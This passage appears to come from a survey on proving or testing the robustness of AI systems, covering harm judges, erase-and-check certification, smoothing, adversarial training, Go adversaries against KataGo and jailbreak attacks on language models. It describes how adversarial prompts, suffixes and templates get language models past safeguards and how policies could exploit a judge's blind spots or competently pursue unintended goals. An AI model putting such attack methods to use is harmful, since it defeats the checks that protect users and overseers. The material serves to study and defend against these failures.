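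Developers can use a second model, a judge, to score answers for harm, and require the score to stay below a limit for every prompt in the input set. The policy and the judge are both networks, so in principle a verifier could treat them as one. But the proof would only bound the judge's score, so a policy could meet the specification while returning a harmful answer that the judge scores below the limit. High accuracy on ordinary answers is not enough to prevent this, because an adversary will search for the judge's mistakes, and training that rewards low scores can push the policy toward them.

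Language models usually give every token some probability, so a specification that forbids an output outright cannot hold unless another program blocks that output. The specification must instead limit the output's probability or assume that the decoder always picks the most likely token. Each token also becomes part of the next input, so a bound on a 100-token reply must cover 100 steps, and it can loosen with every step, as it does for controllers.

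### Complexity and specification

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two difficulties in verification, complexity and specification. Complexity means that it is very hard to prove anything about a model that does interesting work. He thought this might be manageable if developers train the model to be easy to verify and the model satisfies the property being verified by a wide margin. He also suggested three ways around the specification problem, which at first seemed fatal.

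One option is to use the judgment of an overseer, a person or system that evaluates the model's outputs, as the specification. A person's judgment isn't a formula that a verifier can check against, so developers would first have to train a model of the overseer, and that model would itself have to be reliable on adversarial inputs. But the overseer model can be much slower than the policy, because it doesn't have to run when the policy is in use. Verification would then transfer reliability from a slow model to a fast one.

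Amplification builds a stronger overseer from many calls to a weaker one. If developers trust their model of the weak overseer, they also get a trusted model of the stronger one, and can repeat the process. They still need a trusted starting point, and Christiano suggested beginning with a small range of questions, with weaker models, or with a simple, explicit core of reasoning in place of a human.

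Christiano's last suggestion needs no explicit specification. A relaxation in effect gives the adversary extra moves, such as setting a hidden unit to a value that no real input produces. If even this stronger adversary cannot break the specification, that proves no real input can. Christiano proposed extending a program that recognises catastrophes to the unreal situations these moves create, then searching those situations for catastrophes. He noted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a traditional certificate. He found none of his three suggestions satisfactory on its own.

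Christiano also wanted a guarantee weaker than full reliability. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically, or an attacker exploits it. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought worst-case guarantees against benign failures were probably unnecessary and perhaps impossible, but had more hope for guarantees against malign ones. Training makes a part of the model competent only if that part does something on the training data. A model that competently pursues a wrong goal in rare conditions must therefore use parts that also run during training, where researchers could inspect them. He conceded that the line between benign and malign failures is not always sharp. If a system searches for the strategy that best satisfies its prediction of what people want, a small error in the prediction can produce a plan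 that works against them.

A commenter objected that the missing specification still seemed to be a fatal problem, and that passing guarantees from one model to another would take too much computation, since most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Christiano replied that an overseer model somewhat slower than the policy should make verification only somewhat slower. The commenter answered that worst-case guarantees would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and relatively more in complex environments. Christiano doubted that this is true in general, because some properties may be easy to satisfy, meaning that a model with the property exists close to any given model, while the task itself uses nearly all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that the extra computation is not clearly an obstacle in every case.

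The results for image classifiers suggest that robustness to small changes is not an easy property in this sense, because training one network for provable bounds at 8/255 lowered its ordinary accuracy by nearly 20 points. Nobody can make a comparable measurement for malign failures yet, because nobody can define them formally. The commenter also doubted that inspecting a model could ever give a guarantee, because nobody could show that the inspection tools reveal every failure in a form people understand. Christiano's replies did not address this objection.

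### Choosing the input set

Whatever the specification, a proof also needs an input set, and for text none of the usual choices is fully satisfactory:

| Input set | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | Up to three words replaced by synonyms | Leaves out other rewordings |
| Bounded insertions | Up to 20 tokens added to a known prompt | Leaves out prompts that are not on the list |
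| Embedding regions | Small changes to the numbers that represent each token | May contain no other real text |
| All prompts | Any text that fits in the context window | Far too many texts to check one at a time |

### Erase-and-check

For bounded insertions there is a simple and complete argument. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, consider an adversary who takes a harmful prompt P and adds up to d tokens so that a safety filter will accept it. Their defence, erase-and-check, works as follows when the adversary adds tokens at the end:

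1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the rest. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labelled any of these texts harmful.

Suppose an adversary adds 12 tokens to the end of a prompt P. The procedure runs the filter on the full input, then erases up to d = 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each erasure. The twelfth erasure restores P exactly. If the filter labels P harmful, the procedure must therefore reject this input and every other version of P with up to 20 tokens added to the end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ such versions, and checking any one of them takes at most 21 runs of the filter. The guarantee depends only on the filter's output for P, so proving it requires no bounds on the filter's layers.

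The theorem guarantees that, under any attack of this kind, erase-and-check rejects at least as large a share of harmful prompts as the filter catches without an attack. Certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured this accuracy at 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. A much smaller model, DistilBERT, which they trained for the purpose, caught all 120 prompts held back for testing. Without the erasures, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

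However, the adversary can choose a different P. If the 120 test prompts were a random sample from some population, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the filter catches at least 97.5% of that population, and an adversary can pick from the rest. An adversary can also reword or translate P, and erasing text doesn't undo that. The certificate limits only which prompts get through, not what the language model writes in reply to them.

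A filter that labelled every text harmful would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so this figure means little without the error rate on safe prompts. Erase-and-check does not guarantee a limit on that error rate. In tests that erased up to 20 tokens from the end of each prompt, it accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 as the classifier and 98% with DistilBERT.

The number of checks grows quickly if the adversary may add tokens elsewhere. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

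| Added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6, scattered anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

There are 166,751 ways to remove up to three tokens from a 100-token prompt (1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700, for zero, one, two and three tokens). With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues needed an average of 0.3 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. These times were possible only because the test prompts were much shorter than 100 tokens.

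More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly labelled one harmless text in 1,000 as harmful, and its errors were independent, 1,811 checks would reject 84% of safe prompts. Real errors overlap. Kumar and colleagues also reduced them by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. The trained filter still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when the procedure erased each block of up to 30 tokens in turn. Llama 2, which had no such training, got worse much faster. Checking only a random subset of the shortened texts saves time and worked well in tests, but the guarantee no longer holds.

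### Word swaps and votes

Erasing tokens doesn't help against word swaps, because removing the new word does not bring back the old one. Randomised smoothing can handle them if it hides words instead of adding noise. In each copy of the text, the program keeps s of the n words, chosen at random, and hides or replaces the others. If an adversary changes d words, a copy can be affected only if at least one of them is among the words kept. The probability of this is

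Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With n = 20 and s = 2, Δ is 10% for one changed word, 19.5% for two and 28.4% for three. Suppose there are two possible answers and one of them gets 75% of the votes. It keeps its majority after any two changes, since 75% − 19.5% is more than half, but three changes might overturn it. Large certified sizes require hiding most of the text, which makes it harder for the base model to answer.

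*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hidden words with synonyms so that the text stays readable. It uses GPT-3.5 as the base model, with 2,000 examples for each task and 1,000 altered copies of each example. The table gives the average number of word swaps the paper reports as certified, at 95% confidence.

| Task | Hidden words masked | *CluCERT* |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.58 |
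| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problem (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 1.16 |

Even these small numbers probably overstate what the method proves. A language model first shortens each text to the words it ranks as most important, and the certificate counts changes to the shortened text, but a swap in the original could change which words are selected. Before counting votes, the program discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group. Khilji and colleagues showed for image smoothing that discarding copies in this way can invalidate the usual formula. The proof also requires two texts to produce identical copies whenever the kept words agree, but the synonym that fills a gap depends on the word it replaces.

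All three tasks have short answers that are easy to compare. Votes are harder to count for open-ended replies, because two sampled replies are rarely identical. A program would first have to group replies by meaning, which again requires a judge.

### Regions around the embeddings

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Bound propagation can handle a small region around a prompt's embeddings in much the same way as a region around a photograph. Some verifiers use zonotopes for this. A zonotope is the set of all points

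c + Gb

where c is the centre, G is a grid of numbers and b is any list of numbers between −1 and 1. Two quantities can depend on the same entry of b. If x and y both equal b₁, the verifier knows that x − y = 0, whereas intervals would give [−2, 2]. Affine layers turn one zonotope into another exactly. For a nonlinear function, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds an interval that covers its error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA to push such sets through language models.

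*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The aim is to show that the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the check succeeded on 40% of 50 samples. The method relies on a safety factor chosen by experiment. A factor of 1.5 raised the success rate to 54%, but some of the results were unsound. A factor of 2 gave no unsound results in 150 trials on GPT-2, which is encouraging but still consistent with an error rate of about 2%, so these results are not proofs.

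A region this small probably contains no other token's embedding. If so, a proof would cover numerical disturbances inside the model but not any other prompt a user could type. Larger regions would include other tokens but loosen the bounds. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen whose stated goal is an abstract domain (a family of sets for enclosing a network's values) for large GPT models.

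### Can some prompt always bring out bad behaviour?

If the input set contains every prompt, there may be no guarantee to prove. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, derived a prompt length that is enough to bring out an unwanted behaviour. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Suppose a language model's output distribution is a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊, where P₋ has weight α before any prompt. A prompt changes the weights, and if it is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊, the model's continuation will mostly follow P₋. A sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the two components are.

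Behaviour has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ. The theorem shows that a prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With α = 10⁻⁸, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about five sentences. Safety training that made α 10,000 times smaller would add fewer than two. Generating 1,000 replies and returning the best-behaved one would add about 1.4. A fixed opening instruction that tells the model to behave well raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length.

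Any distribution can be split into two components, so the mixture assumption is weak. The other conditions are much stronger. P₋ must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from P₊ by at least β per sentence, however long the text becomes.

The theorem requires the model to contain a bad mode that persists once it starts, not just a positive chance of bad behaviour. Suppose each sentence a model writes has a one in a million chance of being bad, regardless of what came before. No prompt can make bad sentences more likely. A component that wrote only bad sentences would produce n of them in a row with certainty, but the whole model does so with probability 10⁻⁶ⁿ. The component's weight cannot exceed 10⁻⁶ⁿ for any n, so it must be zero, and the theorem doesn't apply.

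Real language models adapt to their context, which makes such a mode plausible. Wolf and colleagues could not extract a model's true components, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. Text sampled from this copy turned the ordinary chat model towards the same behaviour within about three sentences, close to their estimate. An opening instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiments covered disagreeable behaviour and opposition to immigration, so they are weaker evidence about the behaviour that developers train hardest against.

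Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length might in theory protect a well-aligned model. However, their formula gives a length sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work. A guarantee would require a theorem that no prompt below a certain length can bring out the unwanted behaviour.

### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

The verifiers described so far use no information about what a network has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights, and knowing the algorithm might make proofs shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a task small enough to check on every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and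 63. On average, the models are correct on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs.

Each model has one layer with one attention head. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the number 50 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention. The three copies of 49 share the rest, so the output narrowly favors 50.

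Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this description to different degrees, and each gives a valid lower bound on accuracy. The table shows averages over the 151 models for some of these strategies.

| Strategy | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the model's parts separately | 95.31% | 34 million |
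| Also use the attention and copying pattern | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the remaining parts | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Simplify, with a cruder bound on the error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, then proves that the results cover all other sequences. Shorter proofs must use more knowledge of the mechanism, and they give looser bounds where that knowledge is incomplete. A more faithful description of the mechanism made the bounds tighter.

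The looseness comes mostly from what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. The weights contain a simple algorithm plus small remainders with no visible pattern. Experiments suggest that these remainders hardly matter. Removing the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a short proof can't include a check of how each remainder acts on each input, so it has to use a worst-case bound on their effect.

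In the example with 50 and three copies of 49, the model's attention and copying put the score for 50 ahead by only about 1.5. A direct connection from the input to the output adds numbers of around 2.5 to the scores, apparently for no purpose. A proof that uses only the size of these numbers must count this input as a possible mistake. The errors from several parts can also add up or magnify one another. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding as a key obstacle to short proofs, and it is likely to get worse in models with many layers.

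These proofs also bound average accuracy over 16,777,216 equally likely inputs. A lower bound of 95.31% still allows almost 790,000 wrong answers. Ruling out all wrong answers would require a bound above 1 − 1/16,777,216. If most of these models resemble the average one, which gets about 13,000 inputs wrong, no proof could establish such a bound for them.

### Circuits that a solver can check

A proof can cover a small part of a larger model instead of a whole small model. A circuit is a set of components inside a network that together perform a particular task. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a model of GPT-2's size.

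Somani first searched for an existing circuit, but a sparse one made the wrong choice on one of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with two kinds of bracket, the circuit that got all 512 right needed all 144 of the model's attention heads. He therefore rebuilt part of the model. He removed the normalisation layers, which divide by a quantity that depends on the input, and used piecewise linear functions that a solver can handle more easily. He then replaced attention heads with short explicit programs and retrained only the weights attached to them.

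The final circuit has three connections. For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, exact arithmetic proves that:

- the circuit always chooses the correct mark;
- content that is irrelevant to the task does not affect the choice;
- removing any connection causes a mistake on at least one prompt;
- the choice survives every change of up to 0.01 in each number of the circuit's last hidden layer.

A program could check the first three by going through the list, but the last covers infinitely many changes. Its proof is short because the two marks' scores are linear in those numbers. Let u and v be the two marks' lists of output weights, and let M be the correct mark's lead in score. Changing each number by at most ε reduces the lead by at most ε × Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|, so the choice stays the same if M is larger than this. The smallest radius across the prompts was 0.015, and all the proofs together took 67 seconds.

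Somani states that the proofs cover only the rebuilt circuit, on the listed prompts and with exact numbers, and compare only two of the vocabulary's tokens. The solver found a counterexample outside the list. The original model also has another way to do the task, since it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts without two of the heads involved. A proof about one circuit therefore does not establish what the rest of the model might do.

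### Replacing the model with an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating the whole model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one token at a time and combines the weights of its transitions. Existing tools can prove properties of automata over infinite sets of texts, such as all texts that follow a pattern. The translation starts with a transformer that has a single attention layer. For a query q, the layer returns a weighted average of the values vⱼ:

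Σ vⱼ e^(q·kⱼ) / Σ e^(q·kⱼ)

A program can compute this one token at a time by keeping running totals for the numerator and denominator. But q comes from the last token, so the program needs separate totals for each possible last token. In a deeper model, q depends on the whole text so far, so a fixed set of totals is no longer enough.

To build the automaton, a program fills a table with the model's outputs on every pair of short texts joined together, then compresses the table. If the table has rank r, an automaton with r states reproduces the outputs exactly up to the chosen length. Otherwise the automaton is an approximation, and a proof about it applies to the model only if it accounts for the error. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, texts of up to two tokens give 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth has kept them from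 trying the method on real transformers.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a black-box model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. The test adds up the absolute differences in probability over all texts. Even if the total is only 0.01 and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, up to 0.5% of the model's outputs could still be forbidden.

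## How much do adversarial testing and adversarial training establish?

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will never give a harmful reply, so developers mostly search for harmful replies and train the model to avoid the ones they find. Unlike proof, this adversarial testing works on models of any size, and a person can judge each output, so nobody has to define "harmful" formally. A successful attack reveals a real failure, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the search may have been too weak.

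### Training against an attack

Adversarial training makes the attack part of the training procedure. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Madry, Makelov and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with label y, δ for the adversary's change, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change to each input. The outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep this loss low.

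To search for the inner maximum, training uses projected gradient descent, the same kind of attack that α,β-CROWN tries before attempting a proof. For changes with an L-infinity limit of ε, each step computes

δ ← clip(δ + a · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇L shows which way to change each input value to raise the loss, a is the step size, and clipping returns any value past the limit to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and a = 2/255, a value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps. After a fixed number of steps, the program updates the weights on the altered image as it would on an ordinary training example. With ten steps per image, training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

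Adversarial training works well when measured by attacks. It produced the CIFAR-10 networks that keep about 74% accuracy under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255, but that figure is only an upper limit on their true robust accuracy.

A gradient search can miss a violation even in the earlier one-input network, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) with x between −1 and 1. If the specification requires y to stay below 0.4, the network violates it at x = 0.5, where y = 0.5. With steps of 0.1, an attack that starts at x = 0.1 reaches that violation in four steps. An attack that starts at x = −0.5 never moves, because both ReLUs are off there and the gradient is zero. Half of all starting points fail this way. Ten random starts would all fail only about once in 1,000 tries, but for an image classifier nobody knows what share of starting points leads to a violation.

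If 60 of 100 images are truly robust and the attack breaks 30 of the other 40, the measured robust accuracy is 70%. Adversarial training can make this error worse, because it favours any change in the weights that lowers the loss at the points the attack finds. Such a change may make the network robust, or it may only flatten the loss around the training images, so that the gradient no longer leads the attack to adversarial examples that still exist.

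### Defences that looked strong

Several early defences worked by making gradients uninformative, often without their designers realising it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven depended on this effect. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

Researchers responded with standard attack suites, which make it harder for a defence's designers to choose a weak test. Croce and Hein released the best known, AutoAttack, in 2020. It runs four different attacks with no settings to tune. In tests on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, often by more than ten percentage points.

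A fixed suite of attacks makes results comparable, but a real adversary can study the defence first. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences for language models, although the original tests of those defences had found almost no failures.

### Planted cases and the cost of an attack

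An average over test images also hides how easily the weakest cases fail. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted such cases in the training data. They took the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images that a reference network placed closest to a decision boundary and replaced each label with the class that network ranked second. A network adversarially trained on this data learned the wrong label for 67% of the relabeled images. An attack limited to changes of 8/255 restored the original label for 91% of those it had learned wrongly, and changes half that size were enough for 61%. An ordinary attack with the full 8/255 succeeded on only 37% of correctly classified test images.

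The 91% is weak evidence of how many ordinary images are at risk, because an image with a deliberately wrong label, surrounded by similar images with the right one, is bound to be fragile. The planted images are more useful for checking certificates. Jung and Szyller repeated the test on a smoothed classifier and on a network trained with provable bounds. The attack restored 27% and 32% of the labels, respectively, but never with a change that a certificate had ruled out. For the smoothed classifier, the average certified radius was 0.061 around the planted images and 0.449 around ordinary ones, correctly indicating that the planted images were weak points.

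Evaluations can also measure how much computation an attack needs. Computer security specialists have long rated systems by their work factor, the computation needed to break them. Tests of language models usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries, even though a try may take a single run of the model in one kind of attack and more than a hundred in another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it has succeeded on half of the test prompts. This measure can show that a defence has increased the computation an attack needs, even if the attack still succeeds.

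### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether high average skill brings robustness. Players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. KataGo, the strongest public program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a tree search, and its "visits" are roughly the positions it examines before each move.

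KataGo is far stronger than any person on average. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start. Most experts had expected him to lose even with that advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The input set is also unusually clear, because an opponent can only make legal moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It played early, weak versions first, then stronger ones with deeper search as it improved.

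The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this attack with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary. This one, mentioned at the start, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then fail to respond when the ring was about to be captured. It was trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

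This adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo through one specific weakness, which human experts have also learned to exploit. The win rates are only lower bounds on how often an adversary can beat KataGo, because a better adversary may exist. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can compute the best possible strategy against KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started some of its training games from positions that occur in the ring attack. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender trained against each other in turn. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design of earlier programs was to blame. New adversaries beat all three:

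| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | Ring | 512 | 81% |
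| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on attack positions stopped the original adversary from winning any games. But further training of the adversary brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. A separate adversary found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and later cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training that adversary took 6% of the compute used to train the defender.

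In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final defender had not trained against the separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The defence did help when the defender searched more deeply. At 4,096 visits, this adversary won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. The adversary from the last round did much better at high search, but it used 26% of the defender's compute.

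The vision transformer lost most of its games to an adversary adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Convolution is therefore not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

Most of the successful attacks on the Go networks use a ring of stones, varying its size, its shape and the stones inside it. A person who has understood one version can easily defend against the others, but the networks seem to learn each version separately. There are so many possible versions that learning them one by one may never be enough.

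Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, so a faster search would allow many more rounds. The adversaries also trained against a program that never changed, which gave them an advantage. A program that kept learning while people attacked it might be harder to beat, though a proof about one version would not automatically apply to the next.

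Another option is to train against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that, in a different two-player game, such methods generally make policies harder to exploit than single-player training does. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half of its games against every policy tested. The KataGo project began switching its training to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. The earlier result gives little reason to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness.

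### Language models

In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a deliberately simple standard to avoid having to define harm in general. One model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier filtered out those in which somebody got hurt. On ordinary stories, the filter reduced the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Contractors then looked for texts that the classifier got wrong, and the researchers trained it on those texts.

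After this training, contractors needed 44 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 20. With a software tool, the time rose from 13 minutes to 26. The filter took about twice as long to fool as before, but still less than an hour on average. Its very low failure rate on ordinary stories did not reveal this weakness.

Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Succeeding on half of the prompts took 20 times as much compute on the larger model for a compute-intensive attack that uses the model's gradients, but only 2.8 times as much for a lighter attack that uses ready-made templates. These ratios partly reflect the compute needed to run the models. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run takes about 14 times as much compute, while the separate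 model that judges the replies takes the same amount. The success rates after ten tries are easier to interpret. The gradient attack's rate was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, while the template attack's was 99% and 94%.

Further training can undo earlier gains. In Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with public versions from each stage of training, the template attack succeeded on 50% of prompts after training on example answers. The success rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In Qwen3-4B, another small model, safety training reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites prompts in ordinary language, from 98% to 75%, but raised that of the gradient attack from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training prompts, which were all in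 natural language. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over.

Giving a model more time to reason seems to help more consistently. In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning reduced the success of various attacks on two reasoning models, in many cases towards zero, with important exceptions. Search has a similar effect in Go. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of its experiments, reports that one ring adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. However, extra computation can correct a mistake only if the policy evaluates the relevant possibilities correctly once it considers them. The 72% win rate against the original KataGo at 10 million visits suggests that some blind spots remain even after a great deal of search.

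### The cost of finding the next failure

Christiano used a simple model to explain why testing might always fall short. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find a policy's Nth failure. A year is about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year of searching finds roughly two dozen failures, and doubling the search time finds only one more. If the policy encounters 1,000 times as many situations in use as it did in testing, it will have about ten failures that testing missed. Christiano expected something like this because the world is far more complex than any training procedure.

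The doubling is an assumption, and nobody has measured such a rate. If a policy had only 20 failures, the same formula would let testers find them all in less than a month. But they would not know they had finished, because they would also see a further month without failures if the next one took a year to find. The commenter who questioned Christiano's ideas about verification similarly argued that adversarial training might remove every catastrophic failure, but that it would be very hard to know that it had.

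Christiano suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. Tools for inspecting a network could point the adversary towards likely failures. The adversary could also get credit for finding an input on which the model's internal reasoning looks dangerous, even if the output is harmless. He warned that repeatedly training on whatever the tools reveal might remove only the failures people can recognise.

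### Giving the adversary more freedom

A more radical way to help the adversary is to let it do things that no real attacker could. Christiano saw the relaxations that verifiers use as a way of doing this. The extra moves make attacks easier to find, but if no attack exists even with these moves, the proof may be much shorter than one that checks every input individually. The extra moves must be limited, because an adversary with full control over a network's internal values can make the network output anything.

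In relaxed adversarial training, which Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger described in 2019, the adversary describes a kind of situation instead of supplying a complete input. The method does not require a formal proof. Suppose a policy misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number that nobody knows how to factor. An adversary could not produce that input during training, but it could describe it. An overseer would then inspect the policy's internal workings and estimate how likely it is to behave unacceptably in such a situation, and training would reduce that probability. Making the estimate is difficult because it requires predicting a policy's behaviour on inputs nobody can produce, and no existing tool does this reliably for a large model.

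Latent adversarial training is easier to carry out. It splits the network into early layers h and later layers g, and lets the adversary alter the values that pass between them:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

The inner search again follows the gradient. With text, this is easier when the attack changes hidden values, which vary continuously, than when it changes the prompt, which is made of separate tokens. Casper, Schulze and colleagues tested latent adversarial training in 2024 on image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved performance on unaltered data and robustness to kinds of attack not used in training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that relaxed and latent adversarial training could speed up the search for attacks in Go.

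A search over hidden values that finds no failure is still not a certificate. In the one-input network above, the two ReLUs return 0.5 and 0 at x = 0.5. An adversary that may change each value by 0.1 can make them 0.6 and −0.1, which gives an output of 0.7. No real input can produce more than 0.5, so training may target a failure that cannot occur. At x = 0.2, the ReLUs return 0.2 and 0, and changes of 0.1 cannot reach the values at x = 0.5. The region searched around a training example can therefore include impossible states and leave out real ones, and a gradient search may miss the worst point even inside that region. A proof would require replacing the search with bound propagation.

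## Can the probability of failure be bounded instead?

If a policy passes every test on a random sample of inputs, a tester can bound how often it fails, but this proves nothing about the worst case. A policy that fails with probability p on each input passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above 3/n, that probability is below about 5%. After n clean tests, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies this rule to a program that passed all 604 tests, and concludes only that the program's failure rate is below about 0.5%.

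Three million clean tests still allow a failure rate of one in a million, or 1,000 expected failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. A person or program also has to judge every output. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit on the true rate doubles.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If no input becomes more than k times as likely after release, the failure rate is at most 3k/n, which is 0.1% with three million tests and k = 1,000. An adversary who finds an input that causes a failure and keeps submitting it can make k so large that 3k/n exceeds 1 and no longer limits the failure rate.

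### Forecasts from the most dangerous queries

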